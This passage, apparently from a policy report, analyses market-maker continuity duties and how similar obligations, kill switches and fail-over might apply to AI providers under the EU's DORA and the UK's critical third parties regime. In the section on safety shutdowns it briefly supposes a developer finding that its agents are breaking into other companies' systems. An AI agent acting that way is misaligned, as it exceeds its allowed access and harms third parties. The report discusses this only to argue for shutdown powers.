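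This reply is less convincing for the clause about a firm's own risk management. In a margin spiral, the European rules excuse a firm from quoting just when it runs short of collateral and its withdrawal would push prices down further. No exchange has to announce this, so traders may not know that the duty has lapsed until the quotes disappear.

Direct evidence from crises does not settle whether market-maker obligations help under stress. The lawsuit over 1987 rested on allegations, and the stub quotes of 2010 show how firms behaved under a rule that exchanges have since replaced. NYSE promotes its designated market makers as able to absorb imbalances and calm prices on volatile days. In *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?*, Mackintosh (2020) replied that they are mainly active around the opening and closing auctions, so NYSE stocks should be less volatile at those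 times, especially under stress. He doubted that the market makers had this effect in the crash of March 2020. Mackintosh is the chief economist of Nasdaq, which competes with NYSE for listings. The two exchanges also list different kinds of companies, so even a clear difference in volatility would not isolate the effect of the duty.

There is a stronger case for caring more about pay and capital than about wording. A firm that buys 10,000 shares at $100 and sees them fall by 1% loses $10,000, while the rebate on those shares at $0.0027 each is $27. A rebate that small won't persuade the firm to keep buying. The prospect of losing its position as a market maker might, and an exchange can increase what the firm would lose by leaving. In the second version of the invented example, the exchange could hold back $100 of each day's $170 until the end of the year. A firm that left on the last trading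 day would then forfeit $24,900 as well as a position worth about $23,000. Together these exceed the $40,000 loss, so it would stay. The method works poorly if the crisis comes in January, before much money has built up.

It also works only if the firm has $40,000 to lose. Deleting the capital and margin clause from the European list would not give a market maker the money to keep buying, and a firm forced to continue could go bankrupt. A capital requirement addresses this directly if the exchange sets it according to losses in a crisis and lets the firm spend the capital during one. The amount is especially important at NYSE because three firms cover all its listed stocks, and a loss that disabled one of them would leave many stocks without their designated market maker on the same day.

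## Whether continuity obligations could bind AI providers

A continuity obligation is a legal or contractual duty to keep providing a service in bad conditions as well as good ones. Nobody appears to have proposed giving AI providers the kind that designated market makers have. The nearest published proposal, *AI Neutrality* (2026), would require companies that sell access to foundation models (large general-purpose models that other firms build products on) to treat their customers neutrally, much as net neutrality rules were meant to do for broadband. A neutral provider could not favor its own products over a customer's, but it could still cut off all its customers at once.

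### Carrying over a market maker's duties

A continuity obligation for AI providers would have to cover the same points as a market maker's agreement with an exchange. No such agreement exists for AI providers, so the right-hand column is an analysis of how those points might carry over.

| Element | Designated market maker | Possible equivalent for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | A firm in that role for named stocks | A provider that many essential firms rely on, for named services |
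| What counts as service | Buying and selling prices near the best price, for a minimum quantity | Answers within a time limit, from a named model version, up to a stated load |
| Measurement | Share of the trading day | Share of requests answered in every short period |
| Exemption | Extreme volatility, war, the firm's own risk problems | Government orders and safety shutdowns |
| Payment | Rebates and monthly fees | A standby fee |
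| Cost of breach | A lower rebate or loss of the role | Repayment of the standby fee |

If a continuity duty required only availability, an overloaded provider could meet it by sending requests to a smaller, cheaper model, which would answer all of them but might be no use for the work. This would be like a market maker meeting a duty to quote with stub quotes, which are priced so far from the market that they are not meant to trade. The duty should therefore name a model version. Naming the version would also keep the customer's own tests valid, because a retrained model can behave differently under stress even when its scores in ordinary conditions are the same.

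Providers have reasons to object to keeping old versions running. Each one takes up computers that could run a newer version, and it may have a flaw that the newer version fixes. A notice period is a reasonable compromise, since it lets the provider retire a version but gives customers time to test its replacement.

Payment for reliability is harder to arrange for AI services than for market makers. An exchange pays its market makers because easier trading attracts business, and AI services have no equivalent body. A bank will pay for reliability up to the value of its own losses from an outage, but it has no reason to pay to prevent the losses its failure would cause other banks. A levy on all the firms in a market could cover the difference.

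### What 99.9% availability allows

If a provider promises 99.9% availability averaged over a 30-day month, it can be down for 43.2 of the month's 43,200 minutes. It could be down for all 36 minutes of the Flash Crash and still meet the target. A monthly average weights every minute equally, but a service is most likely to be overloaded and fail when its customers need it most.

Shortening the period over which the provider is measured makes more difference than raising the percentage.

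| Promise | Total downtime allowed | Longest single outage allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of each year | 526 minutes a year | 526 minutes |
| 99.9% of each 30-day month | 43 minutes a month | 43 minutes, or 86 across the end of a month |
| 99.9% of each day | 43 minutes a month | 1.4 minutes, or 2.9 across midnight |
| 99% of each 15-minute period | 432 minutes a month | 9 seconds, or 18 across two periods |

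The 15-minute promise allows ten times as much total downtime as the monthly one, but the provider can never use that downtime to be absent from a crisis.

Whether a provider meets its availability target can also depend on whether it counts minutes or requests. Suppose customers normally send 1,000 requests a minute, and ten times as many during a 36-minute crisis in which the service fails completely. The service was available for 99.92% of the minutes in the month, which meets the target, but it answered only 99.17% of requests, which does not. A provider could avoid missing the target by rejecting requests above a customer's usual limit and leaving them out of the count, so the contract has to state how large a surge it covers.

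A sample clause, with invented numbers, might read as follows:

1. In every 15-minute period, the provider answers at least 99% of requests within ten seconds. A late answer counts as a failure.
2. This covers up to three times the customer's average load over the previous month.
3. The provider uses the model version named in the contract and gives 90 days' notice before retiring it.
4. The only exemptions are a government order and a safety shutdown that the provider documents. High demand is not an exemption.
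5. The customer pays a standby fee of $20,000 a month. If the provider misses the standard in two consecutive periods, it repays the last 12 months' fees.

The fifth term is needed because breaking the contract can be profitable if the penalty is small. Suppose the customer's ordinary bill is $100,000 a month, and a simpler contract gives a 10% credit after a bad month. If another customer would pay $150,000 for the same capacity during a crisis, the provider gains by accepting and paying the $10,000 credit. Repaying $240,000 in fees would remove the gain. During the first seven months, however, the provider would have collected less than $150,000 in fees, so the customer might also ask for a deposit.

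A customer could test a provider's continuity promise by tripling its own load for an hour, but the result might be misleading. Suppose the provider owns 150 units of capacity and has 100 customers who each use one unit. One customer's test raises the total load from 100 units to 102, which the provider can easily supply. If all 100 customers triple their load on the same day, they need 300 units, and the provider can supply only half of that. A useful test would have to raise the load of many customers together, which only the provider or a regulator could arrange.

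### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It regulates financial firms' contracts with their technology suppliers and lets European authorities directly oversee those they designate as critical.

Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a contract with a supplier that supports a critical or important function must require the supplier to report anything that might materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels, and to write and test contingency plans. The contract must also set a transition period for the end of the relationship, during which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house.

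The transition period is a continuity obligation, but it starts only when a firm leaves a supplier. In a market crash, the supplier owes whatever service level the contract states. A bank that had agreed to a monthly average of 99.9% availability could still lose service for about 43 minutes during the crash without the supplier breaching the contract. The reporting duty is more useful under stress. European market makers can stop quoting when they run short of collateral without the exchange announcing it, whereas a technology supplier in similar trouble would have to warn its customers.

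These contract terms don't depend on designation, so an AI developer that directly supplied a critical function to a European bank would already need them. If the bank used the model through another software company, the bank's contract would be with that company.

Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities, jointly designate critical suppliers. They consider how widely a supplier's failure would spread, how important its customers are, how much critical functions depend on it, and how hard it would be to replace. They also consider dependence through subcontractors, which matters for AI because many firms use models inside other companies' software.

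ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of these providers in November 2025. Its 19 suppliers include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three companies also develop AI models, but the list contains no specialist developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 thought specialist developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation, but gave no timetable.

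Once the authorities have designated a supplier, a lead overseer assesses factors such as its availability, continuity and ability to handle growth. The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. The act's penalty provision, reproduced by Springlex (2022), covers suppliers that fail to comply with information requests, inspections or demands for follow-up reports. A supplier could therefore face repeated fines for withholding its capacity plans. The provision does not cover recommendations, so it would not punish a supplier for ignoring advice to add capacity.

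Designation could even interrupt a service. Financial firms may use a designated supplier based outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. If a US developer refused, its European financial customers would have to stop using its model. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* reports that financial firms also doubt how far EU regulators can impose their will on foreign technology companies.

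### The UK's critical third parties regime

In the UK, the Treasury designates suppliers as critical third parties, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four. Their oversight began on 13 July 2026. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that five more suppliers followed on 17 November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

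Members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee had recommended going further and using the regime for both AI and cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News (2026). In April 2026, before the first designations, the committee's chair complained that the powers were "sitting unused", Bruce reported for Reuters.

A designated supplier must regularly test whether it can keep disruption within a maximum tolerable level in severe but plausible conditions. According to Conventus Law, a supplier without a suitable testing program has up to 12 months after designation to run its first tests. Designated suppliers must also have measures in place for when a service ends. These requirements come closer to a continuity obligation than DORA's oversight does, because the criterion is whether the service keeps running.

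The regulators also have a much stronger power to direct a designated supplier in writing "to do anything or refrain from doing anything" specified in the direction, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24*. In principle, they could order a provider to keep a model running or to stop it. The duty would apply only once they issued a direction, so a bank could not rely on it when planning for a crisis. The power also covers only suppliers that have already been designated. HM Treasury (2024) expected designation to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation, which is far too long for a provider that turned out to be critical in the middle of a panic.

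| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated | 19, in November 2025 | 9, by November 2026 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
| Duty during a crisis | Meet the service level in the contract and follow tested contingency plans | Be able to stay within a maximum tolerable level of disruption |
| Duty when a service ends | Continue through an agreed transition period | Have measures ready to respond |
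| Strongest instruction | A recommendation from the lead overseer | A written direction to act or stop |

Both regimes mainly cover resilience and exit planning. The UK regime's stated objective is to manage risks from "a failure in, or disruption to" a supplier's services. Suppose an AI system advises 50 investment firms, and during a market panic it answers every request promptly and tells all of them to sell. The service has not failed or been disrupted, so the supplier would pass every test of continuity even though it caused the firms to herd. A regulator might still be able to act.

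The United States relies more on the financial firms. In the speech *Twin Peaks*, Johnson (2025), a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, noted that many technology companies lie outside the agency's direct oversight. A clearing house that outsources work remains fully responsible for meeting the agency's rules on backup systems. A US clearing house would therefore answer for an AI provider's failure, and the provider would answer only for what its contract promised.

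### What ordinary contracts cover

Outside regulated finance, a customer gets only the continuity protections it negotiates. GovLoop's *Continuity by Contract* warns US government agencies that AI contracts frequently lack protections common in older software contracts, such as an exit clause and escrow, in which a third party holds the software's code and releases it if the vendor collapses. The article is weak evidence about banks, which may bargain harder, but it is right to focus on these missing protections. A customer that received a large model's files through escrow would still need the computers and staff to run it.

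Some customers plan for a change of supplier on their own. GitLab's *AI Continuity Plan* sets out how the software company would switch AI vendors if one changed its terms so that it could train models on content from GitLab or its customers. Such a change usually leaves time to plan a switch, unlike an outage during a market crash.

The sample clause differs from both approaches because it covers a surge in demand during the contract. Escrow and exit clauses help a customer recover over weeks or months from a permanent loss of service, but they do little when a provider is unavailable for 36 minutes.

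### Government orders and safety shutdowns

Providers can reasonably object that some interruptions are outside their control. The US order that removed two Claude models for 19 days in June 2026 would have suspended any contractual duty to supply them, since a contract cannot require a company to break the law. But the exemption could cover only the removed models, so that the provider would still have to supply a substitute. It might have to keep an older version ready for routine work, with enough capacity for the customers who depend on the newer one.

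Safety shutdowns are more difficult because the provider makes the decision itself. If a developer discovers that its agents are breaking into other companies' systems, it should stop them at once without first calculating a penalty. Shutdowns made in good faith should therefore be exempt from penalties. But that exemption would tempt a provider that had run out of capacity to call the outage a safety measure.

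To discourage false safety claims, regulators could require a provider that withdraws service on safety grounds to stop every similar use of the model, including in its own products. The provider then couldn't use a false claim to free up capacity and sell it elsewhere. It should also have to explain the decision to a regulator afterward, using records made at the time.

A continuity obligation could require AI providers to prepare for partial shutdowns. A-Team Insight, writing about capital markets, points out that trading systems, risk calculations and record-keeping may share the same infrastructure, so a blunt shutdown could interrupt legitimate services. Stopping only the dangerous workload is more proportionate, but operators need to know in advance which services depend on which systems, and to have practiced the procedure. Otherwise, they may have to choose between leaving a dangerous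 system running and disabling unrelated services.

### Scarce capacity, cost and reliance

Promising capacity to one customer can mean taking it from another. Suppose the provider with 150 units sells the sample clause to only 40 of its 100 customers. In a crisis, those 40 use three units each, or 120 in total. The other 60 still need one unit each but have to share the remaining 30, so half their requests fail even though their demand has not changed. If the 40 are banks and the 60 include hospitals, the clause has protected the financial system by taking service away from patients.

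A provider could avoid this by owning more computers, but they would be idle on most days. It could reduce the cost by using them for work that can wait, such as training new models, and pausing that work in a crisis. The provider could prove that this works by pausing the training during a drill.

Small developers may be unable to afford such guarantees. Regulators can exempt them by designating only the largest providers, as both European regimes do, but banks may still prefer a supplier with a guarantee. Business Quarter reports that AI companies have expressed interest in joining the DORA framework, which suggests they see a commercial advantage in it. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation, and EBA's *DORA oversight* lists the application fee as €50,000, far less than the cost of spare capacity.

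A guarantee against withdrawal that drove out smaller suppliers would leave more banks using the same few models. In a survey Johnson cites, ten providers of foundation models already had almost 90% of the market. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets* (2025) lists dependence on a few AI providers among the causes of herding, so such a guarantee could make herding more likely even before a crisis begins.

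Customers may also respond to a guarantee by giving up their own backups. In a hypothetical example, an AI service fails in 10% of crises, and a bank's backup works in nine out of ten of those failures, so the bank has no working system in 1% of crises. A continuity obligation then cuts the service's failure rate to 2%, but the bank drops its backup to save money. The share of crises in which it has no working system doubles to 2%.

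European law partly addresses this problem by leaving responsibility with the customer. DORA, as quoted by Unified Compliance, requires financial firms to have exit strategies for services that support critical or important functions. The European Central Bank goes further and advises financial institutions to map their dependence on AI and cloud providers and plan fallbacks across several of them, as Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports. A contract could reinforce this by making the guarantee valid only if the customer has tested its backup within the past year.

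Manual work is the most independent backup, but a firm can fall back on it only while it employs enough people who know how to do it. In January 2023, a ransomware attack disabled ION, a company whose software many futures brokers used to process trades. Johnson describes how the affected firms went back to matching and settling trades manually, which delayed their records and the regulator's reports.

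### When to continue and when to halt

A duty to continue service assumes that the service does more good than harm under stress, which is false for a system that amplifies harm. In August 2012, a faulty trading algorithm at the brokerage Knight Capital placed about $7 billion of mistaken orders in more than 150 stocks, and the firm lost $460 million in less than an hour. The algorithm did not use AI, but it caused these losses because it kept running without interruption.

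The same conflict can arise even when each agent in a group is behaving sensibly. If a hundred funds use the same AI agent and all of them sell, the remedy is to pause the agents, but that also removes any offers to buy that they were supplying. A regulator would then have to decide quickly, and with incomplete information, whether the selling or the loss of those offers was the greater danger.

Part of the conflict disappears if the two duties apply at different points. The developer supplies the model's answers, and a trading firm's software turns those answers into orders. The developer could have a duty to keep the model available while the trading firm or the exchange has the power to stop the orders. Staff could then still use the model to analyze the crisis, and people who use it for unrelated work would keep their access. This wouldn't stop herding by people, since traders who read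 the same advice could all sell by hand.

A halt also doesn't help when the agent is the market maker, because stopping its orders means withdrawing from the market. The halt could block only the agent's sales in a falling market and leave its offers to buy in place, but a firm that can't sell what it buys will soon reach the limit on how much it can hold.

Requiring providers to return after a halt may be more practical than forbidding them to leave. In Aldridge's model, market makers that had left together stayed away because the first to come back would have lost money. An agreement could allow an automatic halt of ten minutes, then require all the designated providers to resume together with at least half their normal quantity, so that none would take the losses of returning first. The duty would have to lapse if a provider found that its own program had caused the fall, because resuming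 would restart the same selling.

Someone also has to operate the halt. According to the Congressional Research Service, a CFTC committee recommended human approval or supervision for some high-speed trading, such as trades above a certain value. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) doubted that people could realistically approve every action by an AI agent. The two positions are compatible if people approve only the largest trades and software enforces fixed limits on the rest. If a halt has to wait for a person, it could be delayed by a queue like the one for Waymo's remote staff.

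### Breeden's alternatives

In her speech on 30 June 2026, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised several measures as open questions, without committing the Bank to any of them. For AI trading, she asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals.

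Breeden's other ideas concerned cyberattacks. Key firms might need completely separate backup systems that take over when the main ones fail, or the ability to rebuild their core systems quickly from nothing. One institution might also take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's Power Banking program, launched in 2022. Breeden did not extend these ideas to AI services.

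| Measure | Effect on withdrawal | Effect on herding and amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity obligation | Gives a provider a reason to stay, if it has the means | Can keep a harmful program running |
| Market-wide kill switch | Causes a temporary withdrawal | Stops the harmful orders |
| Separate fail-over system | Replaces the lost service | Helps only if the backup behaves differently |
| Takeover by another institution | Preserves basic functions | Little direct effect |
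| Public policy goals for agents | Could reward staying | Could discourage selling, but gives all agents another shared instruction |

Unlike a continuity obligation, fail-over to a backup works even when the provider cannot perform. A bankrupt or hacked company can't honor a promise to keep the service running, whatever the penalty. For an AI service, the backup should run a different model from another company, because a second copy of the same model would protect against a broken data center but not against a flaw in the model or a government order to withdraw it.

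However, customers who all switch to a backup provider at once can overload it. Suppose three providers serve 50, 30 and 20 units of demand, and each can handle 50% more than it serves now. If the largest fails, the other two can take on only 25 of its 50 units. Half of its customers' requests would go unanswered, even if every customer had a contract with a backup provider. Breeden argued that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than they have so far. A plan for AI fail-over would similarly need to count customers' combined demand.

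Having another institution take over works well for simple, standard tasks. One bank could give another's customers access to cash, but it would struggle to run the other's trading agent, whose instructions and tests were written for a particular model. Firms could prepare by agreeing on a short list of basic functions, such as answering balance inquiries or processing payments, and regularly running them on one another's systems.

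The kill switch is the only measure on the list designed to stop trading, so an exchange would need a plan for replacing the halted agents. Before using it, the exchange would need to know what share of the standing offers to buy came from AI agents. If the share was 10%, the other traders could probably manage without the agents for ten minutes, but at 80% the exchange would need other buyers committed in advance, under a continuity obligation of their own.
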